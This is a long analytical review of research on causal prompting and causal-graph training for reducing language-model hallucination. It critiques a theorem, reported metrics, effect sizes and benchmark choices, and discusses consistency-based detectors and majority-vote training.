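Other studies make it plausible that causal graphs help. Xu and Fu's graph-guided method consistently outperformed standard prompts, and their tests showed that the graph's accuracy mattered. Li and colleagues trained four models on 25,368 examples to write a causal graph and then reason from it. Accuracy on CLADDER reached 95.33%, slightly above the human score of 94.8%, and results on HaluEval improved by 10%. The HaluEval result links causal graphs to a hallucination benchmark, although training changes a model more than a prompt does.

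### What the theorem assumes

Ma and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for CIP. Let Q be the question, F the relevant facts and S any irrelevant or misleading material. The document X mixes F with S. The true answer Y* depends on the facts and the question, and the plugin computes a graph R from the document and the question:

X = φ(F, S, noise)

Y* = g(F, Q, noise)

R = τ(X, Q)

The hallucination risk of an input W, which is either the document or the graph, is the lowest error rate that any reader could achieve with it:

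risk(W) = minimum over all readers π of P(π(W) is not an acceptable answer)

The theorem states that, in the worst case over changes to the irrelevant material, risk(R) ≤ risk(X), and that the graph's risk is strictly lower if there is a spurious causal path S → X → Y*.

The proof assumes that the graph keeps everything in the document that bears on the answer, is unaffected by irrelevant material, and allows the true answer to be identified. These assumptions are most of what an experiment would need to establish. For example, if the plugin left the repainting out of its graph of the reservoir source, a reader who had only the graph could not explain why the bridge closed. A 7-billion-parameter extractor seems most likely to leave something out when documents are long and full of distractions.

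### Why an ideal reader gains nothing

Even if the assumptions hold, the graph cannot have a strictly lower risk. Suppose someone finds the best possible way to answer from the graph. A reader with the document and the question can run the plugin, obtain the same graph and answer in the same way. So:

risk(X, Q) ≤ risk(R)

This is true for every mixture of facts and irrelevant material, including the worst one. Combined with the theorem's own inequality, it makes the two risks equal. (A reader who had the document but not the question could do worse than a reader of the graph, because the plugin used the question to draw it. But both of the experiment's prompts include the question.)

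The paper concedes most of this in its appendix. According to a remark after the main proof, the two risks are equal if the graph preserves the relevant information exactly.

The condition for a strict improvement also contradicts the paper's definitions. The path S → X → Y* requires an arrow from the document to the true answer, but the equation for Y* contains only the facts, the question and noise. The bridge, for example, would still have closed for repainting if the document had been different.

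The claim in the appendix that any fixed predictor does at least as well with the graph as with the document is wrong as stated. A predictor that answers perfectly from documents but writes nonsense when given a graph is a counterexample. The proof compares applying a predictor to the graph with turning the document into the graph and then applying the same predictor. These are the same procedure, so they have the same error rate.

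The theorem also assumes that the graph replaces the document, whereas the causal prompt in the experiment contains both, so all the irrelevant material is still there. An ideal reader gains nothing from an added graph that it could have drawn itself. Ma and colleagues also derive that CIP makes the input denser in facts, because the graph is shorter than the document. That cannot apply when the prompt contains both, since it is then longer than a prompt with the document alone.

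### Real models have limits

None of this shows that CIP fails, because real models are not ideal readers. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) gives the example of an intercepted, encrypted message. The message contains a great deal of information about the sender's plans by the standard definition of information, but a reader who cannot break the code can use none of it. Decrypting the message creates usable information for that reader. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) makes a related argument about learning and proposes a measure of how much structure an observer with limited computing power can extract from data.

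Drawing a graph could help a language model in a similar way. A model that fails to use one sentence in the middle of a 16,000-token document might use the same fact when it appears in a short list at the top of the prompt. Whether it does depends on the model, the document and the accuracy of the plugin. The theorem covers none of these, so it gives no reason to expect any gain.

*Externalized CPDAG Summaries Improve LLM Causal Deduction* (2026) tests how a real model uses such a graph. Qwen3.5-27B first drew a graph from a set of premises and then answered a question. On 128 questions, it got 89.1% right when it was given only its own graph and 93.0% when it was also given the premises. The graph therefore did not fully replace the premises, which is a reason to keep the document in the prompt, as CIP does.

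The study then replaced the model's graphs with correct ones from a solver. This changed none of its answers to the 122 questions for which the model had drawn a usable graph. All the improvement came from the other six questions, for which it had not. Tests with altered graphs also showed that a graph's content, not just its format, could change the answer. Ma and colleagues could run the same test on CIP by changing an arrow and checking whether the answer changes.

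### A count reported as a rate

The CIP paper's abstract reports a gain of "+2.6 points in Attributable Rate (AR)", while its results section reports a gain of 2.61 percentage points in AC. Both refer to the increase from 0.35 to 2.96 supported claims per answer, which is neither a rate nor a percentage. The table comparing GPT-4o's prompts also mistakenly lists an "AR" of 2.96, although AR cannot exceed 1.

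The mislabelling does not make the count wrong. But the count cannot show whether hallucination fell without the total number of claims per answer, which Ma and colleagues do not give. The following table assumes, for illustration, that GPT-4o's direct answers averaged two claims:

| Prompt | Claims per answer | Supported | Unsupported | AR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2 | 0.35 | 1.65 | 0.18 |
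| Causal, short answers | 3.5 | 2.96 | 0.54 | 0.85 |
| Causal, medium answers | 6 | 2.96 | 3.04 | 0.49 |
| Causal, long answers | 17 | 2.96 | 14.04 | 0.17 |

All three causal rows fit the published AC. In the first, hallucination falls by two-thirds. In the second, the rate improves but the number of unsupported claims nearly doubles. In the third, neither the number nor the rate improves. The total number of claims for each model and prompt would show which row is closest to the truth.

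The only published information about the change in AR is a column of effect sizes headed "Cohen's d (AR)". Cohen's d is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely the individual scores vary. Scores between 0 and 1 cannot have a standard deviation above 0.5. GPT-4o's effect size of 0.48 would therefore mean a gain in AR of at most 0.24, and Qwen-2.5-7B's 0.16 would mean a gain of at most 0.08.

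Those improvements are worthwhile if real, but much smaller than they appear from the counts. In the example with two claims per direct answer, GPT-4o's AR could reach only about 0.42 under this limit. Its causal answers would then average at least seven claims, about four of them unsupported. However, the effect sizes for CCS contain errors, so it would be unwise to rely on the AR column either.

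### Loops in 95% of answers

A direct CCS of 0.05 means that 760 of GPT-4o's 800 direct answers contained a causal loop. This is very hard to believe. One HaluEval question asks which highway gives access to a certain road, and the correct answer is "U.S. Highway 60". This answer contains no causal claims, so the published algorithm gives it a score of 1. If all 200 HaluEval samples were like this, they alone would raise the average to 0.25.

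CLADDER makes the figure even less plausible, because its questions describe acyclic graphs and require a yes or no. Even if all 40 loop-free answers were to CLADDER questions, GPT-4o would have written loops in its answers to the other 260.

The number of loops also fits poorly with the claim counts. A loop between two events takes two causal claims, one in each direction, so 760 answers with loops would contain at least 1,520 claims, an average of at least 1.9 per answer across the benchmark. With 0.35 supported claims per answer, AR under the direct prompt would be at most 0.18. These figures would mean that GPT-4o contradicted itself about causes in almost every answer and rarely stated a supported fact.

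A more likely explanation is that the scoring program gave 0 to answers without causal claims, contrary to the published algorithm. CCS would then measure how often an answer states causes without forming a loop. Its rise from 0.05 to 0.40 could mean that GPT-4o mentioned causes more often once the prompt supplied a list of them, which would not show that the answers had become less contradictory. Running the published algorithm on the saved answers and counting those with no causal claims would test this explanation.

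### Effect sizes that cannot be right

Each answer's CCS is 0 or 1, so the average determines how widely the scores vary. For GPT-4o:

standard deviation = √((0.40 × 0.60 + 0.05 × 0.95) / 2) = 0.38

Cohen's d = (0.40 − 0.05) / 0.38 = 0.92

Ma and colleagues report 0.42. The other six models show similar discrepancies:

| Model | Rise in CCS | Reported d | d implied by the averages |
|---|---|---|---|
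| GPT-4o | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.92 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.90 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.37 | 0.23 | 0.85 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.52 |
| Qwen-32B-Preview | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.63 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.51 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.26 | 0.33 | 0.63 |

Scoring the answers on a sliding scale from 0 to 1 would not explain the gap, because intermediate scores vary less than scores of exactly 0 and 1 with the same average, which would make d larger. For GPT-4o, a rise of 0.35 with a d of 0.42 requires a standard deviation of 0.83, above the maximum of 0.5 for scores in this range. Dividing by the standard deviation of the paired differences, as some researchers do, would still give GPT-4o a d of at least 0.61.

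The p-values have the same problem. Llama-3.1-8B's CCS rose from 0.07 to 0.25, or from 56 loop-free answers to 200. Such a change would give a McNemar's statistic of at least 81, which practically rules out chance. Yet the paper reports a p-value of 0.002, which does not meet the paper's own threshold of 0.001.

The published averages imply larger effects and stronger significance than the paper reports, so these errors do not exaggerate the effect of CIP. But the averages and the effect sizes cannot both come from the same scores. The CCS of each answer would show which is wrong.

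### Differences between the two prompts

The direct prompt tells the model to answer "concisely and accurately", while the causal prompt just asks it to answer. Asking for concise answers is a serious disadvantage when the score counts claims. A model that follows the instruction might answer a yes-or-no question from CLADDER with "Yes", which gives the scoring program nothing to count. The causal prompt leaves the model freer to explain its answer, and each supported step adds to AC.

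This could account for much of the rise in AC, although the direct prompt's instruction to be accurate might also have reduced errors. If Ma and colleagues added "Let's think step by step" to the direct template, the instruction to be concise may also have lowered the step-by-step score. Rerunning both prompts with the same instruction would show how much the wording matters, without new data or software.

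The response times raise another doubt about the comparison of GPT-4o's prompts. The direct prompt takes 6.92 seconds and CIP takes 3.83, exactly the times reported in a separate test that compared searching the web step by step with searching all at once. A direct prompt involves no web search, so Ma and colleagues may have copied the times from one table to the other. But if CIP did use web results, the model may have received information that was missing from the direct prompt. The exact prompts sent to each model would show whether it did.

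### Who drew the reference graph?

The program scores an answer by comparing the answer's claims with a knowledge graph extracted from the source documents. Ma and colleagues do not name this extractor. The CIP plugin extracts the same kind of graph from the same documents, so they may have used the plugin for scoring too.

Suppose they did, and that the plugin misread the reservoir source as stating that the flood closed the bridge. The error would then appear in both the causal prompt given to the main model and the reference graph. If the model repeated the false claim, the program would count it as supported. It would count a direct answer that correctly named the repainting as unsupported, because the reference graph would not contain that relation.

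Shared wording could distort the scores even without such errors. A model with the graph in its prompt can copy the names of entities and relations exactly, which makes them easy to match. A model answering directly might write that the bridge shut so crews could paint it, and the program might not match this to the same fact in the graph.

This objection would be much weaker if the two graphs came from independent extractors, although similar wording could still give CIP some advantage. Having human raters compare the claims with the documents, without knowing which prompt produced each claim, would avoid the problem altogether. According to the paper's conclusion, the supplementary material compares AR and CCS with human judgements, but the appendix contains no such comparison.

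### Do the questions match the benchmark?

The CIP paper lists CLADDER as its source for "long-document comprehension" and reports that all 800 samples have contexts of between 4,000 and 16,000 tokens, but CLADDER's questions are far shorter. A program generates each one by choosing a causal graph and probabilities, computing the answer and writing the problem as a short story (Yu and Luo, 2026, *CaDO*). In a three-sentence example from *CRAwDAD* (Vamosi, 2025), talent and effort both affect admission to elite institutions, the correlation between them among admitted students is given, and the question is whether talent affects effort.

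Ma and colleagues do not describe padding the questions with irrelevant text. Padding would be a reasonable way to test whether CIP copes with noise, but the results would depend on what the padding contained.

The reported subject areas do not match the source datasets either. The paper describes 30% of the samples as legal and 20% as financial, or 400 samples in total. CausalBench supplied only 300 samples, so at least 100 legal or financial samples would have to come from HaluEval or CLADDER. HaluEval covers topics such as film, sports and technology, and many CLADDER questions use meaningless words in place of real causes and effects.

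The paper is also inconsistent about its models. The results include Gemini 1.5 Flash, but the table of model settings leaves it out and lists DeepSeek-V3. The introduction cites a different set of seven, including Mistral, Baichuan and Vicuna.

These discrepancies do not favour either prompt, provided that each model answered the same questions under both. But they make it unclear whether the gains apply to long, noisy documents, which CIP is meant for. Publishing the 800 samples would resolve most of the uncertainty.

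### Counting right answers instead

Ma and colleagues could have avoided many of these problems by counting how many answers were correct, since CLADDER and HaluEval both supply the correct answers. CLADDER's worked solutions are less reliable than its final answers. Yu and Luo found that 2,766 of 8,532 solutions contained a line of arithmetic that was off by more than 0.05. Evaluators should therefore score the final yes or no rather than check a model's claims against the worked solution.

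A separate experiment in the CIP paper measures accuracy on a set of questions that the paper does not identify. The text gives results for the causal prompt, ranging from 60.50% for GPT-4o to 10.25% for Qwen-2.5-7B, but no matching figures for the direct prompt. Ma and colleagues report that GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 improved significantly in causal consistency, long-text understanding, information density and logical consistency, but they do not include accuracy among these improvements.

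*Caliper* (2026), the closest independent test, gives some reason for caution. It compared a direct prompt for a single yes or no with a causal reasoning scaffold on CLADDER questions. The scaffold lowered accuracy on questions in their original wording by 10.6 points for Llama-3.1-8B and 12.8 points for Qwen2.5-14B. This is not a replication of CIP, because the scaffold did not supply a graph from a separate extractor. But Llama-3.1-8B was also tested in the CIP experiment, where its count of supported claims quadrupled.

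## Whether more consistent answers contain fewer false statements

Ma and colleagues report higher causal consistency for all seven of their models, but no matching gain in accuracy. The causal proposal needs the first to bring about the second. The argument for it has three premises:

1. Causal prompts make a model's answers more consistent.
2. Consistent answers are more often true than inconsistent ones.
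3. This still holds when a prompt or training produced the consistency.

Premise 3 does not follow from premise 2, because premise 2 is about what people observe in a model's answers and premise 3 is about an intervention. Similarly, a low flame on a gas grill usually means that the gas is low, but turning down the flame does not lower the gas level.

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions several times each. On 600 of them it gives the same answer every time, and 540 of those answers are right. On the other 400 its answers vary, and its most common answer is right on 160. Agreement is then a good sign of truth, since accuracy is 90% when the answers agree and 40% when they vary. Now suppose a new prompt makes the model give its most common answer every time. All 1,000 answers are consistent, but 300 are still false, so the accuracy of consistent answers has fallen from 90% to 70%.

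### Do causal prompts make answers more consistent?

The best direct evidence for premise 1 is that CCS rose in the CIP experiment, although the score may partly reflect how often answers mentioned causes. CCS also covers only loops, so the rise doesn't show whether a causal prompt makes answers to reworded or negated questions agree.

Results for reasoning in general are mixed. When Gu and Chen switched on GPT-5.4-mini's reasoning, the share of question families it answered entirely correctly rose from 60.3% to 85.4%. GPT-5.4 gained nothing overall, but it scored 97.7% with reasoning when questions about "all" and "some" were excluded.

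In other tests, reasoning was associated with less consistent answers. Step-by-step prompts lowered transitivity in almost all of Liu and colleagues' comparisons. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) asked models for the probabilities of future events and of their negations, which should add up to 100%. On questions based on news articles, 52% of the pairs from the early reasoning model o1-mini were at least as inconsistent as 50% and 60%, compared with 43% of those from GPT-4o-mini, which answered directly. Premise 1 therefore seems true only for some models and some kinds of consistency.

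### Why agreement is a sign of truth

Most questions have one right answer and many wrong ones, so errors tend to scatter. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) describes a simple case in which half of the training texts give the right answer to a question and the other half are spread evenly over N wrong ones. A model that reproduces these frequencies gives the right answer 50% of the time and each wrong answer 50/N% of the time. With five wrong answers, the right one is five times as likely as any of them. If there is only one wrong answer, as when many people share a misconception, the two are equally likely.

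Two detectors from 2023 use this idea. SelfCheckGPT samples several answers and checks how far they conflict with the model's main answer. Semantic entropy groups sampled answers by meaning and measures how widely they are spread:

entropy = −Σ p × log p, where p is the share of samples in each group

If all ten samples name the flood as the reason for the bridge's closure, the entropy is 0. If eight name the flood and two name the repainting, it is 0.50. Higher entropy counts as a warning that the answer may be wrong.

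Both methods look only at answers. Wang and colleagues, whose New York example showed a model repeating the same wrong city, built a detector called RACE that also looks at the reasoning. A small model first reduces each line of reasoning to its essential steps. RACE then adds up four scores:

- how far the steps in the main answer conflict with those in the other samples
- how widely the sampled answers are spread
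- how poorly the main line of reasoning predicts the sampled answers
- how many of the names and other entities in the original reasoning are missing from the essential steps

Each detector's score is its AUROC, the chance that it rates a randomly chosen false answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen correct one. Guessing scores 50%, and a perfect detector scores 100%. The table gives results for QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, on four sets of factual questions. SINdex is a refinement of semantic entropy.

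| Detector | HotpotQA | TriviaQA | NQ-Open | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 55.3 | 65.2 | 51.0 | 80.3 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 70.0 | 78.5 | 65.5 | 57.0 |
| SINdex | 78.2 | 88.8 | 72.5 | 79.2 |
| RACE | 81.0 | 91.0 | 76.3 | 77.4 |

With five samples per question, RACE scored between 72% and 91% across seven reasoning models. This is good evidence for premise 2. Agreement between samples is far from a guarantee that an answer is true, but it separates true answers from false ones much better than chance.

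Agreement between answers also seems to remain useful when a prompt asks for reasoning. With Qwen2.5-14B, SelfCheckGPT scored 57% to 68% under a direct prompt and 72% to 87% under a step-by-step prompt. The two prompts led to different errors, so the scores are only loosely comparable.

On HotpotQA, conflict between lines of reasoning was about as informative as the spread of answers (75–80% against 74–78%, across five models), but only when the comparison used extracted steps. Comparing the raw reasoning worked much worse. A similar check might suit causal prompts. If a model draws a different causal graph each time but always reaches the same answer, the answer probably deserves less trust than its consistency suggests.

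### Errors that repeat every time

Checking whether a model's answers agree cannot reveal an error that the model makes every time. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) calls this a self-consistent error. The researchers took a model's main answer and 15 further samples, and counted a wrong answer as self-consistent if all 16 had the same meaning. They tested detectors separately on self-consistent errors and on other errors, mixing each set with the same number of correct answers. The ranges below cover four models and two datasets.

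| Detector | AUROC, self-consistent errors | AUROC, other errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 36–54% | 82–92% |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 53–75% | 67–85% |
| Classifier trained on the model's internal activity | 75–86% | 86–96% |
| The same, plus a second model's internal activity | 81–93% | 89–98% |

The poor result for semantic entropy follows almost from the definition. A self-consistent error has an entropy of 0, the lowest possible, so no correct answer can look less suspicious. If the detector uses the same samples, its AUROC on these errors is at most 50%, and it is lower whenever some of the correct answers vary. (Fresh samples could push it slightly above 50%.)

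Larger models make fewer errors, but on the science questions of SciQ, almost all of the drop was in errors that vary between samples. Self-consistent errors stayed about as frequent or became slightly more so, so they made up a growing share of the remaining errors. A prompt could have the same effect by removing only the varying errors. The model would then be more accurate, but agreement between samples would be a weaker sign of truth.

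Tan and colleagues also found that different models rarely share these errors. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. Someone checking an important answer should therefore learn more from asking a second model than from asking the first one again.

### What happens when someone enforces consistency

Forecasting allows an unusually clean test of premise 3 because researchers can adjust probabilities until they are consistent, then check whether they have become more accurate. Paleka and colleagues measured inconsistency as the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecasts. If a forecaster gives a 60% chance that the bridge will close this month and a 60% chance that it will stay open, the trader can profit whether or not it closes.

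They applied ten such checks and compared the results with Brier scores. A Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and answering 50% every time scores 0.25.

More consistent models were better forecasters. The correlation between overall inconsistency and the Brier score was between 0.49 and 0.85, depending on the questions and the measure. The best single check tested whether the probability of two events together equals the probability of the first times the probability of the second given the first. Its correlation reached 0.92 on questions from prediction markets. The negation check was much less reliable, with a correlation of 0.60 on the market questions and −0.36 on the news questions. Paleka and colleagues point out that part of the overall relationship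 exists because better models tend to be better at both consistency and forecasting.

They then enforced consistency on GPT-4o-mini. For each question, a program generated logically related questions, asked for forecasts on all of them, and moved the forecasts to the nearest consistent set. Most versions repeated this process on the adjusted forecasts. The following results are for the news questions after four rounds, and lower numbers are better in every column.

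| Check enforced | Inconsistency on that check | Inconsistency on all ten | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.030 | 0.185 |
| Negation | 0.036 → 0.004 | 0.046 | 0.201 |
| Paraphrase | 0.013 → 0.002 | 0.026 | 0.175 |
| Negation and paraphrase | 0.036 → 0.003 and 0.013 → 0.001 | 0.031 | 0.202 |
| Expected evidence | 0.015 → 0.007 | 0.017 | 0.173 |

(The expected evidence check compares a forecast with the weighted average of two others, one assuming that some related event happens and one assuming that it doesn't.)

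Enforcing negation removed almost 90% of the inconsistency on that check, but the forecasts became less accurate and less consistent on the ten checks as a whole. Enforcing paraphrase or expected evidence made the forecasts slightly more accurate. Paleka and colleagues conclude that enforcing consistency did not reliably improve forecasts.

An example suggests why negation might do harm. Suppose the model gives a 90% chance that the bridge will close and a 50% chance that it will stay open. The method compromises on 75% and 25%. If the bridge does close, the squared error on the first question rises from 0.01 to about 0.06, while the error on the second falls from 0.25 to about 0.06. The total error falls, but the score gets worse on a benchmark that includes only the first question. Since models often mishandle the word "not", the method may have pulled good forecasts towards bad ones. Forecasts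 from two paraphrases are more likely to be equally good, so averaging them mostly cancels noise.

Paleka and colleagues also note that a forecaster could pass all three enforced checks by answering 50% to everything. They expect it to be much harder to pass a wide range of checks without a coherent picture of the world. That is the best reason to think premise 3 might hold for a broad enough kind of consistency, but CCS is a very narrow check because it tests only for loops.

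### Training a model to agree with itself

Some training methods reward consistency directly. In majority-vote training, a model answers each question many times and is rewarded for responses that match its most common answer. The method often works well in mathematics, even though nobody supplies the right answers. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) cites an earlier study in which the method raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's majority-vote accuracy on the 500 problems in MATH-500 from 66.4% to 85.2%.

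This is the strongest evidence for premise 3, but it is puzzling at first because the training rewards an error whenever the most common answer to a question is wrong. Wilson and colleagues explain that each training step combines the updates from many questions into one change to the model. At practical batch sizes, a question's own update accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question. In the first batch for one model, the most common answer was wrong on 76 questions, but the combined update still made the right answer more likely on 82% of them.

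What matters is whether the errors have something in common. If a fraction ε of the rewards is wrong at random, then:

expected update = (1 − 2ε) × update from correct rewards

When 30% of rewards are wrong at random, the update is 40% as large but points in the same direction. Wilson and colleagues confirmed this by flipping rewards at random. When they instead flipped the same share by a rule, marking the longest correct responses as wrong and the shortest incorrect ones as right, the update no longer pointed in the right direction. On five models, the errors of majority voting behaved like random ones, but training with correct answers still gave better final results on new questions.

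There are two problems with applying this result to causal prompts. First, a prompt does not change the model, so there is no batch of other questions whose answers could correct an error. Second, false causal claims may well err in the same direction. A small model that labels nearly every pair of events as causal, as in the tests of CHR, makes the same mistake on thousands of questions, and rewarding it for consistency would probably strengthen that tendency. Wilson and colleagues expect the method to fail where errors are shared, such as widely held misconceptions.

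Majority-vote training can also make a model more consistent but less accurate. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a very small model, on problems from AIME, a hard mathematics competition. The model's most common answers were nearly all wrong from the start. During training, the share of responses that gave the most common answer rose towards 100%, and the model's accuracy fell to zero.

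More samples would not have helped. Take a question with two possible answers, and suppose each of m samples is right with probability r. The paper derives these limits for any gap g between r and one half:

if r ≥ 1/2 + g, the majority is wrong with probability at most e^(−2mg²)

if r ≤ 1/2 − g, the majority is wrong with probability at least 1 − e^(−2mg²)

With 33 samples and r = 0.7, the majority is wrong at most 7% of the time. With r = 0.3, it is wrong at least 93% of the time. With 101 samples, these limits become 0.03% and 99.97%. Voting therefore strengthens a model's existing tendency to be right or wrong on a given question.

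The majority answer is wrong much more often on harder questions, according to *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Once training rewards a wrong answer, the model gives it more often, which makes the next vote more lopsided. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) identifies wrong labels of this kind as the main cause of collapse. Correcting the labels that would have changed the training most gave the largest improvement, while other ways of choosing which labels to correct still ended in collapse.

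A model can also pass a consistency test trivially. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026) describes training two models to make their verdict on a set of rules consistent with their verdicts on the individual rules. Inconsistency fell substantially in both, but one, Qwen3-8B, then answered yes to almost every question about a full set. *Position* (2026), which argues for making self-consistency a training goal, recommends combining it with training on correct answers for this reason. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) reviews several safeguards, such as filtering out doubtful majority answers, but notes that the reward still comes from the model's own answers.

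### Training a model to draw a graph first

The most relevant experiment on causal reasoning itself tested CDCR-SFT, the graph-drawing training method that Li and colleagues presented at the AAAI conference in 2026.

To make the training data, Li and colleagues gave questions from CLADDER to DeepSeek-R1, together with the correct graphs and worked solutions. The model described each graph in words, explained the reasoning and gave an answer. A program discarded attempts with wrong answers, which left 6,357 examples. Listing the events and arrows in different orders turned these into 25,368. The program checked only the final answers, so some explanations may repeat the faulty arithmetic that Yu and Luo found in CLADDER's solutions.

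They trained four small open models on these examples, mixed with 10,000 ordinary instructions, and tested them on three benchmarks:

- CLADDER: 1,906 questions with graphs and probabilities like those in training.
- WIQA: 212 questions about how a change affects a process, such as whether fewer frogs' eggs would mean more frogs, fewer or no change.
- HaluEval: 1,500 pairs of texts from dialogues, question answering and summaries. One text in each pair contains a hallucination and the other does not.

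The table gives percentage accuracy on two of them. "Majority vote" is the most common of several step-by-step answers, and CausalCoT is the six-step causal prompt.

| Model and benchmark | Step-by-step | CausalCoT | Majority vote | Trained on answers only | Trained on graphs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, CLADDER | 66.95 | 65.90 | 72.88 | 87.25 | 95.33 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, HaluEval | 48.67 | 51.73 | 43.40 | 44.97 | 54.93 |
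| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, CLADDER | 66.21 | 67.37 | 74.29 | 74.87 | 92.44 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, HaluEval | 43.60 | 46.47 | 35.73 | 43.67 | 48.53 |
| Baichuan2-7B, CLADDER | 51.68 | 50.16 | 52.26 | 69.57 | 72.51 |
| Baichuan2-7B, HaluEval | 45.53 | 45.80 | 47.00 | 42.10 | 50.40 |
| Mistral-7B, CLADDER | 54.25 | 51.10 | 59.60 | 67.58 | 92.76 |
| Mistral-7B, HaluEval | 43.87 | 44.87 | 44.53 | 49.10 | 51.73 |

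On CLADDER, training on graphs beat the best prompt by 18 to 33 points on every model. But the test questions come from the same generator as the training questions, so the gain partly reflects practice on one kind of problem.

On WIQA, which the models had not been trained on, the trained models scored between 44.8% and 55.7%. Li and colleagues had removed every question whose correct answer was "no effect". A model that never chose that option and guessed at random between the other two would score 50% on average.

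### Reading the HaluEval scores

Li and colleagues conclude that better causal reasoning reduces hallucination, based on the last column of the HaluEval rows. They report an improvement of 10% in the abstract and up to 11% in the conclusion. Llama gained 11.5 points over majority voting, but that was the worst of the five prompts on that model. The gains over the best of the five for each model were 3.2 points for Llama, 0.2 for the DeepSeek model, 3.4 for Baichuan and 4.9 for Mistral.

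The scores should also be compared with chance, which the paper doesn't report. Each pair contains one hallucinated text and one accurate one, so guessing would score 50% on average, whether the model judges texts one at a time or picks one from each pair. On 1,500 pairs, a guessing model would score between about 47.5% and 52.5% in 95% of tests. Three of the four trained models scored within that range, and only Llama, at 54.93%, did clearly better than guessing.

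Most of the scores under prompts are below 50%, even though a model that judged every text to be free of hallucinations would get half of them right. A score of 36% or 44% therefore means that the model was systematically wrong or that many of its answers were unusable. The graph training also teaches a fixed way of stating the final answer. If unusable answers caused the low scores, a rise from 44% to 50% could come from clearer formatting alone. Counting the unusable answers in each arm would show whether it did.

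Even a large gain on HaluEval would have limited meaning, because the benchmark tests whether a model recognises hallucinations in text it is shown. A model could improve at this and still write as many false statements as before. Recognition is easier to score than free writing, but the causal proposal is about what models write.

### What the comparisons imply for the three premises

The results for majority voting bear directly on premise 3, because voting makes a model's final answers more consistent without giving it any new information. On CLADDER, voting scored higher than a single step-by-step answer for all four models, by up to 8.1 points. On HaluEval, it lowered Llama's accuracy by 5.3 points and the DeepSeek model's by 7.9, and raised the other two models' accuracy by about a point. For Llama, voting was the best of the five prompts on CLADDER and the worst on HaluEval. One would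 expect this pattern if voting strengthens whichever answer is already more common.

CausalCoT did better than the step-by-step prompt on HaluEval with all four models, by 0.3 to 3.1 points. If the prompts were equally good, one or the other would do better in all four comparisons about one time in eight, so this is weak evidence in favour of causal prompts. The gain is also hard to attribute to better causal reasoning, because CausalCoT did worse than the step-by-step prompt on CLADDER with three of the same four models. The experiment didn't include a direct prompt, so it cannot show whether either kind of reasoning was better than none.

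Li and colleagues describe the errors they want to reduce as logically inconsistent, but they measured accuracy, not consistency. They also had GPT-4o-mini grade the graphs. The average grade rose from 8.49 to 9.56 out of 10 for Llama's graphs and from 8.97 to 9.17 for the DeepSeek model's. A higher grade means that a graph is closer to the correct one, not that the answer is consistent with itself.

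A model can give a true answer even when its reasoning is inconsistent, as one of the paper's examples shows. Asked what would happen if adult frogs stopped laying eggs, a trained model correctly answered that there would be fewer frogs. In its graph, the entry for tadpole survival lists frog reproduction as a cause, but the entry for frog reproduction does not list tadpole survival as an effect. The model's explanation also relies on a direct link from tadpole survival to the frog population, which is missing from the graph.

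### Answers without graphs

To test whether the graphs mattered, Li and colleagues trained a second version of each model on the same questions with only the answers. All four models did better on CLADDER with this training than with their best prompts, and Llama's accuracy rose from 72.88% to 87.25%. But Llama then scored 44.97% on HaluEval, below the 51.73% it reached untrained with CausalCoT. The DeepSeek model and Baichuan also scored lower on HaluEval than with their best prompts, while Mistral's score rose from 46.87% to 49.10%.

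A model can therefore become much better at answering causal questions without becoming better at spotting hallucinations. This counts against the simple version of the hypothesis, that any improvement in causal reasoning reduces hallucination. Li and colleagues could reply that training on answers alone teaches shortcuts and that only the graphs teach causal reasoning. The version trained on graphs beat the other on all three benchmarks with every model, which supports that reply.

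But the version trained with graphs also learned to write a long explanation before answering, while the other learned to answer at once. A third version, trained on step-by-step explanations of the same questions with no graph, would separate the effect of the graph from the effect of reasoning at length. Zhao and Yan's results make that comparison more important, because their small model improved more when trained on longer explanations, which contained no formal graph.
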